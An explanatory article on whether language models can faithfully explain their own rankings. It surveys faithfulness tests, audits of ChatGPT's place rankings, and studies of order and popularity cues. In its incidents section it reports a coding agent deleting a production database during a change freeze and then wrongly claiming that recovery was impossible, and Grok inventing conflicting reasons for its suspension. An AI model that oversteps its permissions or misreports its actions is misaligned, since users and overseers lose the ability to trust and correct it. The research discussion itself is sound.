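# Can a language model explain, when asked, why it gave a controversial ranking?

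## What happens when a user asks a model why it gave a ranking

Large language models are computer programs that continue text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on them. These chatbots will rank almost anything a user names, including companies, universities, footballers and the safest cities in Europe, and will explain the ranking if asked. The explanation may sound right but misdescribe how the model produced the ranking, and asking the model isn't enough to check.

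Suppose a user asks an assistant for the ten most important technology companies in the world. The list puts Apple first, Microsoft second and Nvidia third. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is ninth. The user objects that Apple and Nvidia would have little to sell without TSMC, and asks why it ranks so low. The assistant replies that it ordered the companies by market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares.

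That reply claims that the list follows the companies' order by stock-market value, and that the model used stock-market value to order them. Anyone can check the first claim against a table of market values, but that won't show whether the second is true. The first can easily be true when the second is false. Journalists write a great deal about very valuable companies, so a list ordered by fame might look much like one ordered by value.

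### How the list and the reason come about

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and an unusual name is usually several. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A list of ten companies takes a few dozen rounds. The procedure has no separate step that sorts the companies by some column and prints the result.

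If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j) / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. Suppose that only two names are in the running for first place, Apple with a score of 3.0 and Microsoft with 2.5. At a temperature of 1, Apple comes first about 62% of the time and Microsoft the other 38%. At 0.1, Apple comes first more than 99% of the time. So when two companies score close together, their order in a given reply may be partly luck, and "by market capitalisation" leaves the luck out.

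The scores depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. Whatever the model has learned about TSMC is spread across these numbers, with no separate entry for each company that someone could read. The context is all the text the model has as input at that moment: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and any web pages that a search tool has fetched. At each round, the network uses the weights and context to compute a new set of intermediate numbers, called activations, which it uses to produce the scores.

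When the user asks why, the context holds the original question, the finished list and the objection about TSMC. The model generates a likely continuation of that text, token by token. It does not look up its reasons for the list, because an ordinary chatbot keeps no record of them. Researchers have tested whether the network can still recover something of its earlier processing while it writes the second reply. *How to Get an AI to Lie to You in Three Simple Steps*, an early essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, described asking a chatbot about itself as the start of "a creative writing exercise". That is a little too strong here, since the list is in the context and limits what a sensible reason could be. But a stranger who saw only the list might well guess that it was based on market capitalisation too.

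### Four things people call an explanation

The reply about market capitalisation is a self-explanation, meaning that the model that gave the answer also writes the reason for it, usually in a later turn. The user gets it by asking one more question.

Many current models also write out some working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some products show the trace in full, some show a summary and some hide it. For the technology list, the model might write down revenue, patents and market value as possible measures and pick market value before it lists any companies. It then generates the list with the trace in its context, so the trace can influence the order, while a reason written afterwards cannot.

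An assistant with a search tool may attach links to its answer. At best, these identify pages that were in the context when the model wrote the ranking. If the ranking links to a stock-market table, the user can check the figures there, but the table may have had no effect on TSMC's ninth place.

An investigator can produce a causal account of a ranking by experimenting on the model. She might double TSMC's market value in a table in the prompt, change nothing else, ask the question again many times and see whether the company ranks higher. If she has access to the weights, she can also change activations directly. A factor is a driver of the answer if changing it alone changes the answer, and a self-explanation is faithful if it reports the drivers correctly. These experiments are slow, and a user in a chat almost never has the results.

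### Why people dispute the order

"Important", "safe" and "beautiful" have no agreed measure. Any ranking by such a word depends on an interpretation of the word, and the user reading the ranking did not choose that interpretation.

Kerche, Zook and Graham audited ChatGPT in *The silicon gaze* (January 2026), putting 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, between March and May 2025. An open question had been little use to them. When they asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world, it gave a long answer that set out several criteria. So they wrote questions that named two places, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", and told the model to pick one and reply with only its name.

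They wrote 311 comparisons of this kind, such as which place has smarter people, better bread, better vibes or smellier people. Some had a fairly clear measure behind them and others had none. The places were 197 countries, the states of the US and Brazil, cities in the US and the UK, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the names, because early tests had shown that on some questions the model always chose whichever country came first. For countries, that meant 197 × 196, or 38,612, queries per question. A place gained a point if it won both times, lost a point if it lost both times and got nothing if the two answers disagreed. They then ranked the places by total points.

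ChatGPT generally ranked rich places highly. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, a summary of the audit, reports that when the questions are about which place is happier, smarter or more innovative, the model tends to favour the US, western European countries and some of East Asia. When asked where people are smarter, it put every high-income country in the top group and Chad last. Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries above the middle. On beauty, it favoured neighbourhoods with more white or more affluent residents in all three cities. Wealth does not explain every ranking, though. Iran came first for poetry traditions, Costa Rica came first for vibes, and Nigeria scored highly for its musicians.

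About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common on insulting questions, such as those about stupidity or ugliness, and rarest on questions about safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect the cause is the stage of training that uses human ratings to steer a model towards politer answers, but they lacked the access to confirm this.

The audit covers only one small model, which was already the budget option in 2025, and only in English. The authors compared it with the larger GPT-4o on a single question, which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly, and the two models' choices differed 3% of the time. One-word answers also leave out the hedging that a real user would see. The exact position of any country is therefore weak evidence of what a current chatbot would reply. The general tilt is harder to dismiss, because earlier work cited in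 the audit used a different method and also found more favourable answers about the people of richer areas.

The audit does not establish why the model chose as it did. Kerche and colleagues sort their results into five types of bias. The closest to the technology list is what they call proxy bias, in which something countable stands in for a quality that is hard to measure. They propose that the amount of venture capital stands in for "entrepreneurial spirit", and they note that the ranking of US states by happiness tracks life expectancy and median income. But they left the comparison with outside statistics to later papers and describe their discussion as interpretive. The three researchers had 20.3 million answers and still only suggested possible criteria, whereas a chatbot asked to explain its ranking will name one with no apparent doubt.

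Their tests contain one piece of evidence against the idea that one stored measure lies behind every choice. If the model held a single number for each country and always picked the higher, then whenever it picked Germany over Brazil and Brazil over Chad, it would also pick Germany over Chad. The authors found that this did not always hold for GPT-4o or any other model they tested, so they had to run every pair. They don't report how often it failed. Repeating a query gave the same answer 97% of the time, so a little randomness, together with the effect of name order, may explain some of the failures.

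### When the reason on request is wrong

A user who distrusts a chatbot's answer usually asks for the reason. This went badly in two incidents in the summer of 2025, although neither involved a ranking.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, a language model that can run commands as well as chat. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database, with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze on all changes. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when it saw empty query results. He also asked whether he could get the data back. PC Gamer reported that the agent told him the deletion was irreversible because the command had dropped the existing tables.

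The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post after the data came back: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide described the rollback function as covering database changes.

Most of the public record consists of Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. So the agent was right that the deletion had happened, though it was wrong about the remedy. Neither Lemkin nor anyone reading his screenshots could check the agent's claim that it panicked, which is what a person might say after such a blunder. Some of the contrition was also requested. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had asked the agent to write a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team.

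Accounts of this kind are sometimes accurate. In September 2026 a developer posted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted about 48,000 of his working files while clearing out a test folder. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent then told him to stop and read its message because it had broken something. The story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, but such a report could be correct because a coding agent's context normally includes the commands it has run and the computer's responses, so the model can describe the damage from that text. A chatbot that has just produced a list of companies usually has only the list to work from.

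Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had even less information to draw on when users asked why its account had been suspended. X suspended the account on 11 August 2025, and according to Al-Sibai's *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated*, it was back within half an hour. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) collected Grok's replies. One attributed the suspension to Grok's statement that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza. Others cited technical bugs, X's rules on hateful conduct or users who had flagged wrong answers. In a longer reply to an AFP reporter, Grok wrote that a July update had loosened its filters and that its blunter replies had then set off hate-speech flags. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok did not know the cause. X gave no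 official reason, so outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations, if any, was right.

The suspension happened on X's side, outside the model, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone had given Grok the facts. The case shows that a chatbot can give a detailed explanation, and then a different one, without any sign that it has information about the matter. A model might do better at explaining its own rankings, because the computation that produced them took place inside it, but this case doesn't settle that.

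People still take a model's statements about itself at face value. In January 2026 Reuters, Newsweek, CNBC and others ran headlines that Grok had "apologized" for generating non-consensual intimate images of minors. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked Grok for an apology and it had written one. Techdirt also asserts that Grok has no sense of what is happening, which the episode alone cannot prove. But the request did determine what kind of text Grok produced. Similarly, "Why is TSMC only ninth?" is a request for a reason, and the model can supply one whether or not the ranking was based on any single measure.

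## What makes an explanation faithful and not merely plausible

"By market capitalisation" is a convincing answer because analysts often compare technology companies that way and the list looks roughly consistent with it. Neither fact shows that the model used market capitalisation at all when it ranked TSMC ninth.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's answer. They gave the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with its reasons. If the reasons are plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on them and misunderstand how the program works, a situation they thought might be the worst case.

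They also argued that researchers testing faithfulness should not ask people to rate it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so such ratings measure plausibility. They said researchers should not score explanations against the correct answer to the question either, because a model's wrong answers need explaining as much as its right ones.

### One reply in four situations

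Suppose the assistant replies "I ranked them by market capitalisation" in four situations, and the reply sounds about equally plausible in each.

In the simplest case, the model says it ranked the companies by market value. The list matches a table of market values, and a company moves up or down the list when only its market value changes. Market value therefore helps determine the order, and the explanation is faithful.

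The reply is also unfaithful if the model ranked by fame and the list happens to match the table. A user will find this very hard to detect, because the obvious check, looking up the market values, supports the reply.

An explanation can be faithful even when the ranking disagrees with current data. Suppose the model says it ranked companies by market value and puts Apple first, but Nvidia is worth more on the day of the question. The model may have used market values it learned from older text, in which Apple was ahead. The mismatch is still evidence against the explanation, and if the order matches no table from any recent year, market value probably did not produce it.

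Finally, the model may defend the order well without having used that defence to reach it. It might add that market value is a fair measure of importance because it sums up what investors expect a company to earn. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on how the model produced the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws a similar distinction for people, between normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, and motivating reasons, which the person acting takes to justify it and which guide what she does. A user who asks "why?" may want either kind and has no easy way to tell which one the model has supplied.

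An explanation can also be faithful without justifying anything. An earlier version of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a man called Galahad, whose false beliefs and crazy desires explain what he does but don't justify it. Similarly, if a model ranked TSMC ninth because TSMC appears less often than Apple in English-language text, a model that reported this would be explaining the ranking faithfully, even though the reason is a poor defence of it.

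### Three questions inside one "why"

The user's question about TSMC contains at least three others. Why did the model use this criterion, and not revenue or the number of firms that depend on each company? Why did it have these values for the companies, such as a figure for TSMC below those of eight others? And why did it put the companies in this order, and does that order really follow from the criterion and the values?

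A stated rationale can be faithful on one of these questions and not on another. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that explains an answer by saying that omnivores can use chopsticks, then answers no when asked whether pigs can. Pigs are omnivores, but the two answers are consistent if the model has wrongly learned that they are not, because it has then applied its stated rule correctly to a false fact. In the same way, a model with an old figure for Nvidia can rank companies by market capitalisation exactly as it says it did. Its rationale is faithful about the order but leaves out the values, one of which is wrong.

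A model can faithfully explain how it ordered a list but not why it chose the criterion. Suppose a user spends the first half of a conversation asking about shares, and this leads the model to rank by market value. When the user asks why it chose that measure, the model replies that it is the standard one. This reply misreports the reason for the choice, even if the ranking follows market values exactly.

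The user who objects that Apple and Nvidia need TSMC is disputing the ranking's criterion. Even if the reply "by market capitalisation" is faithful, it doesn't answer that objection, because it gives no reason to prefer market capitalisation to dependence on a supplier.

### Changing a factor and asking again

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, so researchers measure substitutes for it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that these substitutes depend on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so whether an explanation counts as faithful can depend on the test.

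One substitute is the counterfactual test, in which a researcher changes one part of the input, asks again, and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Atanasova and colleagues introduced a version for written explanations in 2023. The researcher inserts a word into the question, and if the answer changes, the new explanation should mention that word.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's explanation mentions an inserted word that changed its answer. In one example, a model reads that four horses are pulling a carriage with three people in it, and judges whether it follows that the horses are scrawny. It gives a 75% probability to "neutral", meaning that the text does not settle the matter. When the researchers insert the word "joyous" to describe the horses, the model gives 94% to "contradiction" and explains that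 the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. The explanation passes because it mentions the word that changed the answer.

Siegel and colleagues found two flaws in the test. A model could pass every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation, since it would then never leave out the word that mattered. The test also ignores any shift that leaves the top answer unchanged. A move from 49% to 51% can count as an effect while a move from 1% to 49% does not. They therefore measured the size of the shift:

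TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the change, and the sum runs over all possible answers. TVD, the total variation distance, ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.70 in the joyous horses example. Over many examples, they calculated the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. A correlation of zero means that the mentions carry no information about which words mattered.

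The two scores can give very different results. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, left out of its explanations only 24% of the inserted words that had changed its answers, which looks fairly good. But the correlation between a word's effect on the answer and its mention in the explanation was just 0.08. The explanations repeated so much of the question that they tended to mention the inserted word whether it mattered or not.

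*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) states that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if that factor changes the decision. For the technology list, the explanation "by market capitalisation" fails if changing market value doesn't affect the order. It also fails if search volume affects the order too and the model leaves it out.

Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that, under this definition, an illogical explanation would score well if it contained the right words. A model could say it ranked companies lower because of their high market value and still get credit for naming the right factor. The test is also limited to factors that appear in the input, because those are all the researcher can change. A user who asks for the ten most important technology companies doesn't supply market values, which the model has learned in training. To test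 their effect, the researcher has to add them to the prompt, and the model may treat figures in a table differently from figures it has to recall.

### Predicting the next answer

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it said no. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled readers about how the model would answer a related question.

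An explanation can be scored on its precision, the share of related questions where the reader's inference from it matches the model's answer, and on its generality, how varied those questions are. For a ranking of companies, "by market capitalisation" is a more general explanation than "TSMC is worth less than Apple", because it implies an answer for every listed company.

A high score may owe little to the explanation, however. Anyone who has seen the list could guess that Microsoft would outrank a small software firm. An explanation can also simply give the answer away, a problem that Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, set out to correct for. "TSMC belongs in ninth place" makes its position easy to predict and explains nothing. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compare an observer's predictions with and without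 the explanation, and divide the improvement by the most that was possible:

normalised gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A is the share of correct predictions. If the explanation raises A from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 0.3. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative gain means that the explanation made the observer's predictions less accurate.

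The weakness of this definition is that a wrong explanation can predict well. If famous companies are mostly the valuable ones, an observer who believes the model ranks companies by market capitalisation will predict most of its comparisons correctly, even if it actually ranks them by fame. The error shows up only when the two measures disagree, as with Huawei, which is famous but not publicly traded. The score therefore depends heavily on which questions the researcher picks.

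Philosophers of science have long separated predicting from explaining. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses Craver's distinction between phenomenal models, which describe and predict, and explanatory models, which identify the parts and activities that produce the result. Researchers who study self-explanations disagree about how to classify simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's behavior. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses it to measure how useful an explanation is. Chen and colleagues treat it as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a human. They note that a model's raw weights are by definition a perfectly faithful explanation, but no human could predict anything from them.

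### Comparing the explanation with the internal steps

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests which compare only outputs measure self-consistency, meaning whether the model's answers and explanations agree with each other, rather than faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to be self-consistent, but a self-consistent explanation can still be unfaithful. The network might use one set of weights to produce the list and another to produce the reason, and the two could still agree in every test.

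Their own measure estimates how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They describe this too as a measure of self-consistency, though one that comes a little closer to the model's internal workings.

Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing an input changes the answer, the researcher has learned that the model's reasoning depends on that input in that context. This seems right for identifying which factors drove a ranking, but such a test does not show how the network combined them.

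Access to a model's internals does not guarantee faithfulness either. Siegel and colleagues point to a method that used activations to detect when a model gave an answer it "knew" to be untrue, but later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Sun adds that agreement with a few selected internal signals may capture only part of the computation. No one has settled how closely the steps behind an answer and its explanation must match for the explanation to count as faithful.

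### The argument that self-explanations are questionably faithful

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that self-explanations are "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable", and that the existing tests are not suited to them.

The paper first argues that a model's explanation is unlikely to come from genuine introspection, because the model generates it by the same process as its answer and has no further information about how that process went. Much of the argument depends on this premise about what networks can do, which the paper supports by citing an earlier argument rather than running its own experiment.

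They hold that a faithful explanation requires the decision and the explanation to be separate, but that asking a model to explain itself can change what it decides. This worry is reasonable when the model explains first, or when the user asks for a ranking and reasons together. It does not apply to the technology list, which the model had finished before the user asked why.

The remaining premise is that models flatter users, invent facts and have biases, so they can give a coherent rationale that does not match the real cause. This shows that unfaithful explanations are possible, but only a test could show how common they are.

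Herrewijnen and colleagues discuss three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind the usual tests of faithfulness. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. But a single model can give different answers and explanations when it runs the same prompt more than once. If it ranks TSMC eighth on one run and ninth on the next, a researcher who changed the company's stated market value between the runs may attribute a chance difference to that change.

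Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Yet removing a comma can change a model's answer. When a researcher edits a prompt to change one fact, the new wording or punctuation may affect the answer on its own.

The last assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Researchers who rely on it delete the words an explanation names and expect the answer to change. But a model can ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still predict a text's sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses sentiment. Heavily edited text can also be so odd that the model refuses to answer.

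Most of these are reasons to test more carefully. A researcher can account for chance by asking the original and altered questions many times and comparing TSMC's average position. To account for the effect of stray commas, she can also measure how much the order changes after edits that should not matter. Stored knowledge is a harder problem, especially for rankings, because the prompt may contain no market values to delete. Even so, Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if removing the words an explanation cites changes nothing, this can count as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

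They would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, for instance by giving a doctor arguments for and against a diagnosis. But they grant that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so faithfulness still has to be established. Showing that an explanation is useful does not show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users make better decisions because they trust the nicer-looking explanations, but they learn nothing from the highlights about how the program reached its answers.

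### The case for judging by prediction

Mayne and colleagues hold that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. A researcher can apply this principle without knowing the model's reasoning process. Mayne and colleagues also avoid odd insertions by using real records, such as those of two patients who differ in one or two features. Because two features can change at once, the test does not assume that each contributes independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues set simulatability aside in a footnote, so they do not reply directly to this approach.

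Mayne and colleagues also estimated how much of the shortfall is due to random variation in the models' answers. They ran two models repeatedly and calculated how well an observer would do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, this ideal observer would reach a normalised gain of 78%, while real observers given the model's explanations reached 36%. Random variation explains why the ideal observer falls short of 100%, but it doesn't explain the 42-point gap between the ideal and real observers.

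To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, whoever wrote it, the researchers swapped each explanation for one by a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by about two to four percentage points. This is some evidence that a model has some special access to its own processing, but most of the gain remained after the swap, so another model could have supplied most of the useful information.

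Prediction is a sensible standard for a user who wants to know what the model will do next, provided that the test questions distinguish between the rival criteria. However, a prediction score is an average, so a good score does not show that the explanation of any one ranking is faithful. The main experiments also used questions with two possible answers. A researcher could break a ranking into pairs, as Kerche and colleagues did with countries, but Mayne and colleagues consider extending the method to free text an open problem.

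### The level of description

An explanation can be faithful without covering every level of detail. If a traveller says "I took this flight because it was cheaper", leaving out what happened in her neurons doesn't make her explanation unfaithful. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) illustrates the point with an example from David Marr, a founder of computational neuroscience. One explanation of bird flight describes aerodynamics and how wings generate lift, while another describes how feathers, muscles and bones work together.

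Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and on what principles. The algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical machinery. The explanation "by market capitalisation" for a ranking of companies is at the computational level. It may correctly describe how the order depends on the companies, but we can't tell from it whether the model compared figures, recalled a published list or did something else.

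Behaviour alone does not show which mechanism produced it. In a debate about language models and linguistics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses commentators who argue that a model can match human behaviour without showing how people process sentences. Likewise, if a model's rankings always match the order of companies by market value, that does not prove that the network contains a sorting step.

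An explanation that leaves out the mechanism is different from one that gets the behaviour wrong. If a traveller says they chose a flight because it was cheaper, but they would have taken it at twice the price, the explanation is false, and we can show this without examining their brain. Likewise, if a model says it ranked companies by market capitalisation, but doubling TSMC's market value leaves it ninth while doubling its fame moves it up, the model's explanation is false.

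A ranking may also have no explanation that is both short and true. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and that some researchers doubt whether many aspects of human behaviour have a functional explanation at all. A model's ranking could come from many weak associations rather than a single measure, in which case any criterion the model named would be an approximation.

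Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to be an approximation, because it simplifies the model and will be wrong for some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask researchers instead to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or ranges of input. By that standard, "by market capitalisation" might be a good explanation of how the model ranked the top five companies but a bad one of how it ranked TSMC, the only company the user asked about.

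## How a language model arrives at a ranking

A chatbot can base a ranking on information stored in its weights, figures in the prompt, or the output of a tool, such as a web search or a program it writes and runs. Some of these sources rule out certain explanations for the ranking, regardless of the order of the list.

### What each route makes possible

If the assistant that ranked the technology companies had no tools, everything it produced about TSMC came from training. The explanation "by market capitalisation" can then refer only to values it learned before its training ended. The explanation "by current search volume" can't be true, because search engines hold those counts and a model without tools can't query them. Its training text probably included some articles about popular searches, but few of those would give comparable figures for ten chip and software firms.

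If the user pastes in a table of market values or search volumes, the model can order the companies by those figures, and anyone can compare the list with the table. The model may still blend the supplied figures with what it learned in training. The next section covers tests of this kind that researchers have run with stock data.

A model with web search can rank companies by current market capitalisation if the pages it fetches give a value for every company. Ranking them by search volume requires a service that publishes search data, such as Google Trends, which reports relative interest rather than raw counts. The model may also write a short program that sorts a table. The user can read the program to see how it set the order, but it won't show why the model picked that column or those ten companies.

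An assistant can combine these methods in one answer. It might recall ten company names from training, look up their market values and sort them in code. The explanation "by market capitalisation" would then faithfully account for why TSMC is ninth rather than eighth, but not for why the list includes TSMC and leaves out ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines.

### Comparing two things by a number

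When a model ranks from memory, nobody can see which figures it has, if any. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, therefore asked models for the figures as well as the comparison. For example, they asked which of two rivers was longer and, separately, how long each river was. Every question named its measure and had a right answer, unlike a question about which item is "most important".

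They used ten attributes: the atomic number of elements, the height of buildings, the population of cities, the population of countries, the elevation of mountains, the heat of peppers, the follower counts of people, the length of rivers, the capacity of stadiums and the enrolment of universities. For each attribute they took up to 1,000 of the best-known items and paired every item with two random others, one from the lower half of the values and one from the upper half. They gave each model 12 versions of each pair, using three wordings that asked for the larger item and three that asked for the smaller, each with the names in both orders. The ten models were open models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

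The models' comparisons often contradicted their own figures. A model might give the Danube as 2,850 km and the Rhine as 1,230 km, then pick the Rhine as the longer river. If the models had compared their own figures, they would have scored consistently and substantially better. The smallest scored barely above chance. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had more accurate figures than some much bigger models but did worse on the comparisons, so inaccurate figures don't explain their errors.

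Questioning a model may not show whether its stated rationale played any part in its ranking. For example, a user who asks for TSMC's market value and gets a sensible number learns that the model can produce the number, but not whether the number affected the ranking.

#### Separating fame from fact

Lehmann and colleagues suspected that three surface cues influenced the comparisons: the items' popularity, measured by page views; the order in which the question named the two items; and co-occurrence, or how closely a name is associated in ordinary text with words like "longest" rather than "shortest".

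It is hard to tell whether a model is relying on these cues or on knowledge, because in real data both usually lead to the same answer. Everest is famous because it is the tallest mountain, so a model that picks the more famous mountain will seem to know about elevation. The researchers therefore built a balanced set of questions, each with four yes-or-no labels: whether the larger item was also the more popular one, whether it came first, whether its name was more closely associated with words for "large", and whether the model's own figures put the two items in the right order. They took the same number of questions from each of the 16 possible combinations of labels. As a result, the more popular item was the larger one in exactly half the questions, whatever the other three labels were.

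They then calculated a risk ratio for each cue:

RR = P(correct | cue points to the right answer) / P(correct | cue points to the wrong answer)

A ratio of 1 means the cue made no difference. For mention order, the reported ratio gives the size of the effect, regardless of whether a model leaned towards the first name or the second.

Mention order was the strongest of the three surface cues in every model. Its ratio for Qwen3-1.7B was almost 2, which is what a model would get if it were right 66% of the time when the larger item was in the model's favoured position and 34% of the time otherwise. Popularity had a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.25. At that strength, a model that is right half the time when the larger item is the obscure one would be right 55% to 62% of the time when it is the famous one. Co-occurrence was the weakest, at about 1.05 to 1.15. The model's own figures mattered more in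 larger models, with a ratio of about 1.5 in the largest. In most of the small and mid-sized models, mention order mattered more than the figures.

The balancing covers only the cues the researchers measured, so something else that correlates with page views could account for part of the popularity effect.

They also fitted a logistic regression, in effect a surrogate rule (a simple formula that reproduces a model's answers). Its only inputs were which item in each pair was more popular and which was more associated with largeness, though it could also account for a general tendency to choose the first or second name. For the smallest models, this rule predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did. For larger models, the figures predicted better, but the rule stayed competitive.

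The largest models also seemed to use their figures more selectively. They tended to follow the figures when the two values were far apart, and to rely on surface cues when the figures were inaccurate or varied with the wording. The smallest models hardly made this distinction. If this carries over to companies, "by market capitalisation" could correctly explain why a model ranked Apple above a small software firm, but not why it ranked TSMC above a close rival in the same list.

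#### Letting the model write out its reasoning

Lehmann and colleagues then let the three Qwen3 models write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement with the models' own figures rose by nearly as much. Writing out reasoning therefore helps these models use their stored information, but not every time. In a sample of traces the researchers read, a model had often settled on its answer before producing any numbers, then used the numbers to justify it. Some traces gave figures that differed from those the same model had given when asked directly.

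Reasoning helps less against the effect of order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how strongly four small models favoured an option because of its position. When the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, this bias grew in three of them, and the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.17 to 2.63. In the fourth, Qwen 3 8B, the bias switched direction and became stronger.

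### How far this carries to current models

The models in the Lehmann experiments are small by 2026 standards, and each question compared only two items. Lehmann and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to rankings of many items or to qualities that aren't measured in numbers. Newer studies test parts of this account on larger models.

The order of the choices no longer seems to affect how models answer questions with clear answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer choices in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the original order and 98.7% with the shuffled one, and the scores of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed just as little. However, order has little room to influence models that get nearly everything right.

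When a ranking calls for judgement, a model's choice can depend on the order of the options. *Tampered ML* (2026) showed models an original machine-learning study design and a version with a planted flaw, and asked them to choose between the two. Models often picked the sound design in one order and the flawed one when the order was reversed. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, showed one of the most visible order effects.

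The same study examined the reasons models gave when they chose correctly in only one of the two orders. Another model checked whether the rationale for the correct choice named the planted flaw. Opus 4.6's rationale did so 92% of the time, yet the model chose differently when the same two designs were in the other order. A user who saw only the correct answer would have read a good argument with no hint that position had any influence.

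Longer lists seem to increase the effect of order on a model's choices. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 candidates, with the right answers spread evenly through the list, and found that the models chose more often from the front as the list grew. This is relevant to a user who pastes in fifty company names and asks for the top ten. It doesn't apply in the same way to an open question, because the prompt then contains no list of names.

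For popularity, the closest newer test is *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026). It kept each multiple-choice question and its right answer fixed and varied the popularity of the wrong answers, measured by Wikipedia page views. The wrong answers were all more popular than the right one in one version and all less popular in another.

Much of their argument rests on a strong negative correlation between being right and choosing a popular option. But in the version where every wrong answer is more popular than the right one, the design produces that correlation, because a model that answers wrongly has always picked a more popular option. The accuracy figures are more informative. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 67.3% right when the right answer was the most popular option and 58.7% when it was the least popular. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.6% and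 55.4%. The ratios are about 1.15 and 1.17, within the range that Lehmann and colleagues found for popularity, although the tasks differ.

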